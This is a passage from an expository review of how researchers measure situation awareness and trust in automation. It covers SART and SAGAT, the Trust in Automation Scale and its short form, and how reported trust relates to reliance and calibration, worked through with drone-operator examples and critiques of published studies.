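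That guess is probably harder to make about people who supervise machines. A platoon leader reveals much of what he knows through the orders he gives and the reports he asks for, but a drone operator may sit still for twenty minutes and look much the same whether he is following every drone or daydreaming. Evaluators who rely on observers should at least have two rate each operator independently, and report how often the two agree. Even high agreement would not prove them right, since both may have mistaken a calm manner for awareness.

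### What recent studies can and cannot show with SART

Researchers still use SART, sometimes alongside probes. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 people used a tablet to help a swarm of 20 simulated robots find a target while avoiding hazards that the robots did not know about. Each person did six five-minute tasks, two for each of three types of hazard. They answered 14 probes at each of two pauses per task and completed SART at the end.

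On the second round of tasks, people with higher probe scores got their robots closer to the target (the correlation between score and distance was −0.61), while SART scores did not correlate with distance. Wattearachchi and colleagues focused on the second round partly because it had produced more significant correlations, so −0.61 may overstate the relationship.

The relationship between the two awareness measures is unclear. The paper gives a correlation of −0.51, which would mean that people who knew more tended to rate themselves as less aware, but the text describes the relationship as positive. The paper also describes the SART score both as U − (D − S) and as the average of all the responses. These two scores can move in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the windy afternoon lowers the formula score from 26 to 17 but raises the average from 4.4 to 5.3, because the average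 counts high demand in the operator's favor. If the researchers used the average, that might explain the negative correlation. As reported, the result doesn't show whether SART and SAGAT agree.

When people in the study repeated the task with randomly scattered hazards, their median understanding rating rose from 14 to 16, mainly because the situation felt more familiar, but their overall probe scores did not improve significantly. Evaluators who relied on the understanding ratings might have concluded that practice had made people more aware.

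Wang and colleagues used SART without probes. Their 18 participants monitored a self-driving car or an autonomous drone as up to three other vehicles approached it. These threats could come from eight positions around the car, or from 14 positions at three altitudes around the drone. Participants watched screens, wore a vest that vibrated to show where each threat was, or used both. The screens were off when participants used only the vest.

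People gave higher overall SART ratings with the vest alone than with the screens alone, and Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration by itself is sufficient for hazard awareness. That conclusion looks doubtful when the scores are broken into their parts. The figures below are sums of the average item ratings. The items used a ten-point scale, so these sums are not comparable with scores from the usual seven-point version.

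| Condition | Understanding | Supply | Demand | SART score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, screens only | 15.0 | 18.0 | 11.7 | 21.3 |
| Drone, screens only | 12.9 | 20.4 | 17.3 | 16.0 |
| Drone, vest only | 14.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 | 21.5 |

With screens only, the score was 5.3 points lower for the drone than for the car because demand was 5.6 points higher. Understanding was about two points lower, but higher supply more than offset that. Switching from screens to the vest raised the drone's score by 5.5 points, with more than half of the gain coming from lower demand. Across both vehicles, the vest alone did not significantly improve people's ratings of their understanding.

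Monitoring may have felt less demanding because the vibrations pointed people straight to the threats, or because people with no screens had less to look at and couldn't see what they were missing. SART scores would rise in either case. The ratings do show that people found the drone harder to monitor than the car, and that they felt they understood more with the vest and screens together than with screens alone. This is useful to know about an interface, but it doesn't show whether anyone knew where the threats were.

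Wang and colleagues chose SART partly because each encounter was too brief to interrupt with a freeze. At the end of every trial, participants also reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order, but the paper does not give the accuracy of those reports. Scoring them against the simulator's record would have directly tested whether people wearing the vest in front of blank screens were as aware as they felt.

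## How well do trust questionnaires measure trust?

Self-ratings suit trust better than awareness, because people can usually describe their own attitudes. Nobody can mark the answers right or wrong, so researchers check whether scores are higher for better machines, whether the items measure the same thing, and whether scores predict what people do or intend to do. The most widely used questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS), easily distinguishes very good machines from very bad ones. But most of the evidence comes from people who only read about a machine or watched one on video, rather than from operators who depended on one.

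### From a list of words to a 12-item scale

Most early trust questionnaires reflected their makers' theories of what trust consists of. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) started instead from the words people associate with trust. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English sorted 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires, and suggested others. The researchers dropped the unrelated and ambiguous words, which left 96. Then 120 people from the university rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, thinking of either people, automated systems or trust in general.

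The researchers kept the 30 words with the strongest links and asked another 30 people to rate the similarity of all 435 pairs. Only ten of these people were thinking of automated systems. The researchers then based 12 statements on a cluster analysis, which groups words that people rate as similar. For example, "sneaky" and "steal" formed one group, which became "The system behaves in an underhanded manner".

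People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five express distrust by describing the system as deceptive, underhanded or likely to cause harm, or the person as suspicious or wary of it. The other seven cover confidence in the system, the security it provides, its integrity, dependability and reliability, and whether the person can trust it and is familiar with it. To get a single score, evaluators reverse each distrust rating by subtracting it from 8, then average all 12 ratings. A drone operator who gives every distrust item a 2 and every trust item a 5 scores (5 × 6 + 7 × 5) / 12 = 5.4.

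Reversing the ratings makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues concluded that it was, because words strongly associated with trust had an equally strong negative association with distrust. For automated systems, the correlation between the two sets of average ratings was −0.95. But this finding is about vocabulary, since the raters were judging words such as "honesty" and "betray" rather than a machine they had used. Averaging their ratings also removed individual differences that would have weakened the correlation. Even if the words "reliable" and "wary" have opposite associations with trust, an operator can find a drone reliable and still be wary of how it behaves in rain.

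The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of human-robot interaction questionnaires, rates the TIAS at 46% because the original paper met six of 13 guidelines for developing a scale. The database's reviewers found no test of reliability or validity in that paper, and could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements as opposed to the words. The rating covers only the development paper, not later research. NASA-TLX, the standard workload questionnaire, is rated lower, at 38%.

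### Telling good machines from bad ones

Later studies have supplied much of the missing evidence. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath et al., 2025) reports two online studies with 270 people each. Each participant read a short written description of one AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. In the first study the application performed well or badly, and in the second it acted with high or low integrity. Participants then filled in the TIAS and rated whether they would use the application.

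The better version of every application got higher trust scores. The differences ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which is very large. At a difference of 2, the average reader of the favorable description gives a higher score than about 98% of those who read the unfavorable one. TIAS scores also predicted intentions. In the integrity study, the version people had read, their demographics and their general readiness to trust together explained 30% to 55% of the variation in their intentions. Adding trust scores raised this to more than 70%.

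Another result suggests that the scale measures something specific to machines. People who were generally more willing to trust machines tended to score higher, although in the first study this held consistently only for the applications that performed well. General willingness to trust other people mostly made no significant difference to scores.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the method. A vignette can state outright that a system performs badly, while an operator has to work this out from a few errors among many correct actions. If a drop in a drone's accuracy from 95% to 90% shifted trust by only 0.2 standard deviations, evaluators would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. The method also explains part of the link between trust and intentions, because people rated similar statements, such as "I can trust the system" and "I would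 follow the system's recommendation", within minutes of each other. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that intentions are not behavior and want studies that measure actual use.

Videos come somewhat closer to experience. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) showed 1,485 people in the United States two short videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the failing chatbot made mistakes such as claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000. On the seven trust items, the average rating was 4.6 for the working chatbot and 2.0 for the failing one, and 4.1 for the working car and 2.1 for the failing one. These differences are about as large as those McGrath and colleagues found. However, the viewers were not vulnerable to either machine,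 and vulnerability is part of Lee and See's definition of trust.

### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Scharowski and colleagues also tested whether the 12 items measure one thing or two. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well an assumed grouping of the items reproduces the correlations in people's answers. A single factor fitted poorly, with an RMSEA (a common index of misfit) of 0.157, when researchers usually want less than 0.06. Separate factors for trust and distrust lowered the RMSEA to 0.103, still well above the target, though two other indices did reach their targets. The results therefore favor two factors over one, but they don't show that two factors describe the answers fully.

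Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the −0.95 from the word ratings. Even the −0.70 is inflated because it combines people who saw good machines with people who saw bad ones, and the bad machines both lowered trust and raised distrust. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

Operators with different attitudes can therefore get the same single score. For example, two drone operators could both score 4.25. The first is new to the job and has little reason to trust or distrust the drones, so she gives every trust item a 3 and every distrust item a 2. The second has flown the drones for months. He trusts them in clear weather but has learned to be wary in rain, so he gives every trust item a 6, four distrust items a 6 and the last a 7. She needs more experience with the drones,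 while his trust may already be well calibrated. Scharowski and colleagues advise evaluators to average the five distrust items and the seven trust items separately, and never to combine them.

The main objection is that the second factor may come from the items' wording. All the distrust items are negative about the system, and all the trust items are positive except for familiarity, which is neutral. Some people tend to give high ratings regardless of the statement, which would raise both scores. This weakens the negative correlation between them and can create a second factor even if people have only one underlying attitude. Researchers have found such splits in usability questionnaires and attributed them to wording. Scharowski and colleagues accept that this could explain their result too, but argue that there are good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust.

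Emotion ratings also provide some evidence that trust and distrust are not exact opposites. Positive feelings while watching the videos correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, whereas exact opposites should correlate equally strongly. Wording could explain part of that gap, since people who give high ratings to everything would also report more positive feelings. A more decisive test would reword some distrust items so that agreeing with a favorable statement indicated low distrust, such as "I feel no need to double-check the system". If these items still grouped with the other distrust items, wording would be a much less likely explanation.

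The two-factor pattern also appears among people who have worked with a machine. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) found two related factors in 503 completed forms from 91 people in six US Army studies. The participants had worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulated environment while supervising a self-driving vehicle.

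Before the analysis, Wright and colleagues removed forms that looked careless. These included forms on which at least three of the first five answers matched at least four of the last seven, a pattern they treated as contradictory. The rule makes sense if distrust is the opposite of trust, but it would have removed the form of the experienced drone operator in the example above. Evaluators studying whether people can trust and distrust a machine at once should keep the forms of people who report both.

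Splitting the score can make an effect harder to detect, as another of their results shows. In one of the six studies, 20 people worked with four versions of an agent that helped them identify threats. The combined score was significantly lower when people had to fill in gaps in the agent's reasoning themselves than when the agent did so. When Wright and colleagues analyzed the two parts separately, the fall in trust (from 5.2 to 4.5) just missed significance, and the rise in distrust (from 2.1 to 2.6) was also not significant. Combining the parts helped here because they moved in opposite directions and a score based on 12 answers contains less random error than one based on five or seven. Wright and colleagues still recommend separate scores, but evaluators with few participants can reasonably report the combined score alongside them.

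The familiarity item fits poorly with either factor. It had the weakest link to the other trust items in both the Army data and the video study. An operator can be very familiar with a drone because it keeps failing. Jian and colleagues kept the word "familiarity" through their first round because older questionnaires used it, even though the students rated it as unrelated to trust. By contrast, the items on confidence, dependability, reliability and trust are so closely related that they almost repeat one another. This overlap raises Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.94 for the trust items in the video study, without adding much information.

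### Does the form push scores upward?

*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original form of the survey (TIAS) skews people's answers toward positive ratings. It also found at least 100 reports that had used the original form, so the bias may have affected many published results.

The order of the items is one possible cause. The five distrust items come first, and an operator who has just disagreed with all five may feel committed to a favorable view of the machine. Wording may also contribute. An operator may answer "not at all" to "deceptive" and "underhanded" simply because a drone's software can't have bad intentions. Each of these answers is a 1, which becomes a 7 after reversal. If the operator then gives a neutral 4 to the other ten items, the combined score is 4.5, above the midpoint, even though the operator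 hasn't expressed any confidence in the machine. Scoring trust and distrust separately would confine the wording problem to the distrust score.

The wording of a questionnaire may even influence how people think about robots. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2021) point out that asking whether a robot is truthful can suggest that robots are the sort of thing that can be truthful. They let people mark an item as not applicable instead of rating it. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a 16-item questionnaire designed for robots, also includes this option.

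An upward bias matters little when evaluators compare two displays using the same form, because it raises both averages. It matters more when they treat a score above 4 as proof that operators trust a system. Evaluators cannot tell whether trust is too high even from an unbiased TIAS score of 5.4 out of 7, because no point on the scale corresponds to a machine that is right 90% of the time.

Evaluators can shuffle the items to reduce order effects, but the shuffled version may not have been validated. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI modify the questionnaires they use. The *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the “Trust in Automated Systems Scale”* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated survey. Replacing "system" with "drone" is probably harmless, but dropping the distrust items is a bigger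 change because the score then covers only part of what the original measured.

### The three-item short form

McGrath and colleagues cut the TIAS to three items for use when 12 would take too long. People rate how confident they are in the system, how reliable it is and how far they can trust it, and the score is the average. The researchers chose these items because they were most closely related to the total score and to people's intentions.

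They tested the short form on 182 new participants in a study of performance and 180 in a study of integrity. Both studies again used online vignettes and stated intentions, this time only about the virtual assistant. Half of the participants filled in the short form and half the full scale. Participants scored the better assistant higher on both versions, and the two versions predicted intentions about equally well. The short form detected the difference in integrity even though none of its items mentions integrity.

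No participant filled in both versions, so these studies can't show whether the short form would rank people in the same order as the full scale. Each participant also rated trust only once, whereas the short form is meant for repeated use. The short form can't measure distrust separately, so the novice in the earlier example would score 3 and the experienced operator 6, and the score would not reflect the experienced operator's wariness. It is still a better choice than an untested question for tracking an operator's confidence during a shift.

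### Other questionnaires

The main alternatives differ in what they ask about and in length. The percentages in the table are HRI Scale Database ratings, which are available for two of the four.

| Questionnaire | Items | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muir's items | One to four ratings: overall trust, sometimes with predictability, dependability and faith | Quick ratings of a machine in use, originally in simulated industrial plants | Predictability and dependability ratings closely followed the trust rating, so many researchers ask only about trust |
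| Körber's questionnaire | 19, on competence, understanding, familiarity, the developers' intentions and trust | Finding out why people trust a system | 62%. The development paper includes tests of reliability and validity |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | 40, or 14 in the short form, answered as percentages of time | Trust in a robot before and after working with it | 31%. The development paper includes a test of validity but not of reliability |
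| Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) | 9, on the system's performance and the person's understanding of it | Operational testing | Its developers tested how the items group together and compared scores with existing scales |

Körber's questionnaire is useful for diagnosing why an operator trusts a drone, because it has separate items for trust based on how well the drone has flown and trust based on the manufacturer's reputation. But according to the database's page *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), Körber added two of the 19 items after completing the analysis, so the published tests don't cover them. TOAST can identify an operator who thinks a system performs well but doesn't understand how it works. Such an operator may be slow to notice when conditions no longer suit the system.

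The Trust Perception Scale comes closest to checking calibration directly. In one item, operators estimate the percentage of the time a robot will function successfully. If an operator answers 95% and the logged rate is 80%, the operator expects too much. But this answer is a belief about reliability, which in Lee and See's account precedes trust and is distinct from it. Two operators may both expect a success rate of 80%, but only one of them may be willing to let the drone fly over a crowd. A practical problem with the short form is that the original paper identifies only 11 of its 14 items, according to the database's page *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024).

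There is little evidence on which questionnaire is best. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cites a finding that the TIAS is less sensitive than other measures, but that finding comes from Kristin Schaefer's paper introducing another questionnaire, the Trust Perception Scale. In an independent comparison, operators would need to use machines of known and varying reliability and fill in several questionnaires in random order.

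### Home-made questions

Many researchers use none of these questionnaires. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* identified 16 kinds of self-report measure and found that the most common was a scale the researchers had made up themselves or used without citing a source. Most of these scales consist of a single question, such as "To what degree do you trust this system?"

The main drawback is that results from different studies are hard to compare. Suppose one team asks drone operators how much they trust the autopilot and gets an average of 70 out of 100, while another asks how comfortable they are leaving it alone and gets 55. The second autopilot may be worse, or the second question may draw lower ratings for the same autopilot. Nobody can tell without giving both questions to the same people. An untested question may also measure something other than what its author intended. Asking how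 accurate a system is, for example, measures an opinion of its competence rather than trust in it.

Using a short questionnaire is less of a problem. The review cites research in which single items from longer scales often predicted outcomes as well as the full scales, if the scale measured only one thing. Researchers can't calculate Cronbach's alpha for a single item, but they can check whether people give the same answer twice when nothing has changed. The review recommends taking short questions from validated scales and citing the source, which takes no more effort than inventing new questions.

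### Rating trust repeatedly during a task

Researchers usually give the TIAS at the end of a task or after each part of it. Suppose an operator instead rates trust in a drone from 0 to 100 every five minutes during a 20-minute flight. The drone loses its GPS signal just before the third rating and then recovers, and the ratings are 80, 80, 40, 60 and 80. These ratings show that trust halved and took ten minutes to recover, which a single rating at the end would have missed.

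Evaluators can summarize such a series using the area under the trust curve. Joining the five ratings with straight lines and dividing the area beneath them by the length of the flight gives an average trust of 65. This average is more representative than the final rating of 80, but it doesn't show when trust changed, since an operator who stayed at 65 throughout would get the same result. To judge calibration, evaluators have to compare each rating with the drone's actual performance at that time. A fall to 40 was appropriate if the drone couldn't navigate without GPS, but excessive if it had a working backup.

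Repeated ratings are especially useful around planned events. In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) measured drivers' trust several times during automated drives in a simulator. In the first of their two experiments, the car asked every driver to take over, but it malfunctioned for only one group. Researchers can therefore compare each driver's trust before and after the malfunction, and use the other group to estimate how trust would have changed without it.

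Munjal Desai introduced an even quicker method in 2012, in which operators report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. They can do this on a cue or whenever they notice a change. Reporting takes almost no time, but it doesn't record how much trust they have, so one press for "down" may mean a fall from 90 to 80 or from 90 to 10. Operators who report only when they notice a change may also stay silent because they missed a fault that should have lowered their trust, so evaluators need a measure of situation awareness to interpret the silence.

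Every rating takes some attention away from the task. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* warns that interruptions can change the nature of the task and impair performance. Ratings may also change trust itself, because an operator asked to rate their trust in a drone may check its instruments before answering. Comparison with a group that does the same task without ratings would show whether the questions affect how often operators check the drone.

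People also tire of long forms. In the Army data, one study gave the 12-item scale up to 22 times and collected 308 of a possible 476 forms. Wright and colleagues had to discard 95 of those because they came from confederates standing in for missing participants or had missing or careless answers. Another study, which gave the scale 17 times, collected 111 of a possible 167 forms. The three studies that gave it three or four times collected 179 of 183. These studies differed in other ways, so the length of the form may not be the only reason for the missing forms.

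For a long session, a sensible compromise is to give the full TIAS before and after, and the short form or a single item from it at natural pauses, such as when a drone has landed. Evaluators can also ask for a rating soon after each seeded fault, but they should ask at uneventful moments too, or operators will learn that a trust question means something has just gone wrong.

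## Does the trust people report predict how they use a machine?

Trust questionnaires predict whether people say they would use a machine, but they are much worse at predicting who will actually use it. People who report more trust than others rely on the machine only slightly more. The link can be stronger when researchers follow the same people as the machine or the situation changes, though even then people's behavior sometimes doesn't match the trust they report.

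### Recording what operators do

Evaluators can record dependence without questioning the operator, but they have to choose which behavior to count. If the operator can switch the machine on and off, evaluators can measure the share of time it is on, or count how often the operator overrides it or takes over. For a warning system, they need one rate for when the warning is on and another for when it is off. If a drone's engine light comes on 20 times in a shift and the operator checks the engine 15 of those times, the compliance rate is 75%. If the light stays dark for 40 other periods and the operator leaves the engine gauges alone in 36 of them, the reliance rate is 90%. Some researchers also time the response to an alert. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* treats a fast response as a sign of trust and a slow one as a sign that the operator wants to check first, but operators also respond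 slowly when they are busy.

Researchers usually measure dependence on a machine that gives advice by how often the operator's decision agrees with the advice. This overstates dependence, because the operator would often have made the same decision alone. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had people answer before and after seeing the advice. They measured how often people switched to the advice when their first answer had differed from it. If an operator's first answer matches the advice on 70 images out of 100 and she switches on 12 of the other 30, her agreement rate is 82% but her dependence is 40%.

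### Why the agreement rate is not enough

The agreement rate also doesn't account for whether the machine was right. Suppose two operators, Ana and Ben, each review 100 images that a drone's software has classified as showing a vehicle or no vehicle. The software classified 80 of them correctly.

| | Software right (80 images) | Software wrong (20 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | accepts 76, rejects 4 | accepts 4, rejects 16 |
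| Ben | accepts 64, rejects 16 | accepts 16, rejects 4 |

Both accept 80 classifications, so both have an agreement rate of 80%. Two other rates separate them:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected / all right answers

(Both names use "reliance" in its broad sense, for any kind of dependence.) Ana's over-reliance rate is 4/20, or 20%, and her under-reliance rate is 4/80, or 5%. Ben's rates are 80% and 20%. If *p* is the software's accuracy, *O* the over-reliance rate and *U* the under-reliance rate, then

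agreement rate = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)*O*

With *p* at 0.8, agreement is 80% whenever *O* is four times *U*. This is true of a perfect judge, for whom both rates are 0%, and of someone who accepts every error, with *O* at 100% and *U* at 25%.

Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one. Ana therefore makes 92 correct decisions and Ben makes 68, which is 12 fewer than if he had accepted every answer. People working with an automated aid are often less accurate than the aid alone, and *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), a dissertation, cites several studies that found this. Ben accepts 80% of the answers from software that is 80% accurate, a pattern known as probability matching. He would do equally well on average by rejecting the software's answer for every fifth image without looking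 at the image, even though his acceptance rate makes him look well calibrated.

The over-reliance rate is hard to estimate because only the cases where the machine is wrong count toward it. Ana's 20% comes from 20 errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 42%. If the software were 99% accurate, it would make about one error in 100 images, so evaluators would have to add errors deliberately to measure the rate.

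### The correlation across people

Patton collected 25 correlations from ten papers that measured trust with a questionnaire and also measured dependence. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. Patton calls this a weighted average, but it matches the simple average of the listed correlations. Weighting them by the number of participants gives 0.16, and the discussion section of Patton's dissertation gives 0.13. All three figures are small enough to support the conclusion that researchers should not use dependence as a stand-in for trust.

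The individual correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, but the extremes come from tiny samples. The 0.71 comes from six people, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.97. Results also differ among the larger studies. The correlation was −0.22 in one study of 98 people and 0.44 in another of 120, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. The strength of the link therefore probably depends on the task, and an average of 0.15 may not describe any particular control room well.

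There are also reasons to think that the average understates the link. If everyone in a study uses the same good machine, most will trust it and most will accept its advice, which leaves little variation to correlate. Imprecise measures weaken a correlation further:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust score × reliability of behavior score)

Suppose the true correlation between reported trust and behavior is 0.4, the questionnaire has a reliability (consistency) of 0.9, and a handful of accept-or-reject decisions has a reliability of 0.4. Researchers should then expect to observe a correlation of only 0.4 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.24. Selective reporting has a smaller effect in the opposite direction, making published correlations look stronger. For example, one paper reported its significant correlation with reliance but left out the non-significant one with compliance.

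Studies of AI advice have found stronger links. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's trust ratings correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so trust accounted for 18% of the variation. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), by Park, Deng and colleagues, 800 people each read an AI's verdict on a moral question and the reasoning behind it. Trust correlated at 0.82 with agreement, but agreement was a second rating on the same form rather than a decision with consequences. Neither rating measured how carefully people had read. When the AI's reasoning was worded confidently, people were less likely to spot errors in it, but their trust and agreement did not change.

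Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, agree with the dissertation and describe the average correlation between trust and dependence across people as "quite low". The dissertation had also found that both tend to rise when a machine becomes more reliable, but it did not compare the increases. The article does, and finds that trust ratings rose about twice as fast. For example, if better software raised an operator's trust by 20 points out of 100, the share of the machine's answers she accepted might rise by 10 percentage points. The exact ratio depends on how researchers match the two scales, but trust and dependence moved together when the machine changed, even though more trusting people were not much more dependent.

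### How a comparison of people can hide a link

These findings are compatible because a correlation between people and a correlation within one person measure different things. Suppose three operators rate their trust from 1 to 7, in clear weather and in rain, and evaluators record how many of the software's classifications each operator accepts.

| Operator | Clear weather | Rain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
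| Supervises ten drones | trust 4, accepts 90% | trust 2, accepts 70% | trust 3, accepts 80% |
| Supervises five drones | trust 5, accepts 80% | trust 3, accepts 60% | trust 4, accepts 70% |
| Supervises two drones | trust 6, accepts 70% | trust 4, accepts 50% | trust 5, accepts 60% |

Whenever one of these operators loses two points of trust, their acceptance falls by 20 percentage points, so the correlation within each person is +1. The correlation across the three operators' averages is −1, because the operator with ten drones trusts the software least but has no time to check it, and so has the highest acceptance. A researcher with only the averages would conclude that trust makes people depend on software less. Most of the correlations Patton collected are also between people.

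Real data that track the same people over time are mixed. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people each took two drives of about 15 minutes in a simulated automated car. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly toward the lane marking four times, and the drivers believed that half their pay depended on how well they drove. The researchers asked aloud for a trust rating eight times per drive. From the first drive to the second, average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8 out of 7, while manual takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per drive.

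Trust and behavior shifted together on average across the group, but the drivers who lost the most trust may not have been the ones who took over most often. A swerve might also make a driver grab the wheel by reflex, regardless of how much they trust the car.

In the study by Holland and colleagues, people's dependence on an automated aid changed while their reported trust in it did not. Eighty people used the aid to help them judge whether images contained more blue or more orange. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Trust, which participants rated every ten images, stayed flat in both groups. Dependence rose in one group and fell in the other, by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, although only the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

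One possible explanation is that people judged each piece of advice separately. An aid that is always right disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and they may already feel unsure in those cases. An aid that is right half the time also contradicts them when they are right and more confident. People would then change their answers more often with the better aid, without having formed a new opinion of it.

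### Does trust explain why people depend on better machines?

Researchers who defend the importance of trust argue that people trust a more reliable machine more and therefore use it more, so trust mediates the effect of reliability on use. Suppose raising a warning system's accuracy from 60% to 90% increases trust by 2 points and compliance by 30 percentage points. If each extra point of trust goes with 5 more percentage points of compliance among people using the same system, trust accounts for 2 × 5 = 10 of the 30 percentage points. The mediation is partial, because the other 20 must come about in some other way.

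Chancey, in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, found this kind of partial mediation among 44 people who flew a simulated aircraft while a second system gave them signals. Trust partly explained why people agreed more often with the more reliable system, but not how quickly they responded. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues separated false alarms from misses in a later experiment with 88 people, *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2016). More false alarms made people comply less, and trust helped explain why. More misses made them rely less on the system's silence, but the evidence favored trust having no role in that effect. The researchers propose that trust matters only when operators face a noticeable choice and something is at risk. An operator has to decide how to respond to an alert, but can rely on a system's silence without making a decision.

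Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 people an imperfect collision warning system for simulated drones. They made its misses and false alarms equally noticeable, and both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts. But people complied more with the system that missed hazards and relied more on the one that gave false alarms. This is sensible because a system that rarely gives false alarms is usually right when it sounds, and one that rarely misses hazards is usually right when it is quiet. A single trust score could not have predicted these differences, because it was about the same for both systems.

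In mediation studies, researchers control the machine's reliability but measure trust without controlling it, so something else may drive both trust and behavior. For example, an operator who notices more of the machine's errors may trust it less and reject more of its answers simply because she sees that they are wrong.

### What else makes people depend on a machine

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators managing four simulated flight tasks at once. They could hand any task to automation, either on their own initiative or when a prompt suggested it. Neither their general readiness to trust machines nor their TIAS scores predicted how much they used the automation, but the type of task did. They handed over resource management on their own initiative in 59 of 68 cases,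 but system monitoring in only 24 of 68. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher.

With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and behavior. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would find a significant result only about a fifth of the time. The aviators' use of the automation also did not differ between its 70% and 90% accurate versions, so they may not have noticed the difference in accuracy during the five-minute trials. If so, they had little reason to trust one version more than the other.

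Self-confidence matters because the alternative to using the machine is usually doing the job oneself. Two operators may both trust an autopilot at 70 out of 100, but the one who rates her own flying at 50 has more reason to hand over control than the one who rates his at 90. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. Making a warehouse task harder did not increase use, but it did not lower people's self-confidence either. *Transparent systems, opaque results* points out that people may rely on an aid more as a task gets harder, but may also trust it less because its errors on hard cases are more visible.

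Even a perfectly rational operator's trust may not predict whether she checks a machine's output, because her decision also depends on the effort of checking. Suppose image-classification software is 95% accurate and each unnoticed error wastes an hour of searching. Accepting a classification unchecked then loses 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes on average. If a check always finds the error, she should check every image when a check takes one minute and none when it takes five, although the software's accuracy and her trust in it are the same in both cases.

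Convenience can lead people to use a machine they say they distrust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI as prone to hallucination and weak at mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily, partly because asking it was socially easier than asking a human expert.

### Scoring calibration

To find out whether an operator's trust is well calibrated, evaluators need the machine's real performance and an answer from the operator on the same scale. The easiest way is to ask what percentage of cases the machine will get right, although this measures a belief about reliability rather than trust as a whole. Suppose image software is 95% accurate in clear weather and 70% in rain, and operators see equal numbers of both kinds of image. Ana expects 90% and 65%. Ben expects 85% and 80%. Evaluators can calculate three scores:

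| Score | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Bias: average estimate minus average accuracy | −5 points | 0 points |
| Average size of the error in each condition | 5 points | 10 points |
| Resolution: change in estimate divided by change in accuracy | 25/25 = 1.0 | 5/25 = 0.2 |

Ben's average is exactly right, but he hardly recognizes that the software gets worse in rain, which is when he most needs to check it. Ana slightly underestimates the software throughout, as people often do, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, but she knows when to be careful. A TIAS score can't be compared with a percentage in this way, so evaluators can only test whether it rises and falls with the machine's performance. Asking operators whether their trust is appropriate is no use, because people who overtrust a machine will usually believe their trust is justified. *Cognitive transparency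 and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* used such self-assessments because it had no measure of system performance.

Accurate expectations do not guarantee good decisions either. Someone who knows that the software is right 80% of the time may still be unable to tell which images it got wrong. Evaluators can measure this ability by subtracting the share of wrong answers an operator accepts from the share of right answers they accept. In the earlier example with 100 images, Ana accepted 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, a difference of 75 percentage points. Ben accepted 80% of each, a difference of zero.

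Operators also need some way to learn when the machine was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant prompted to argue for particular answers. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed an assistant with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly. A drone operator who never learns what was really in the images is in a similar position, so evaluators who find poorly calibrated trust should check what feedback operators receive before blaming their attitudes.

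## What do eye movements reveal about awareness and trust?

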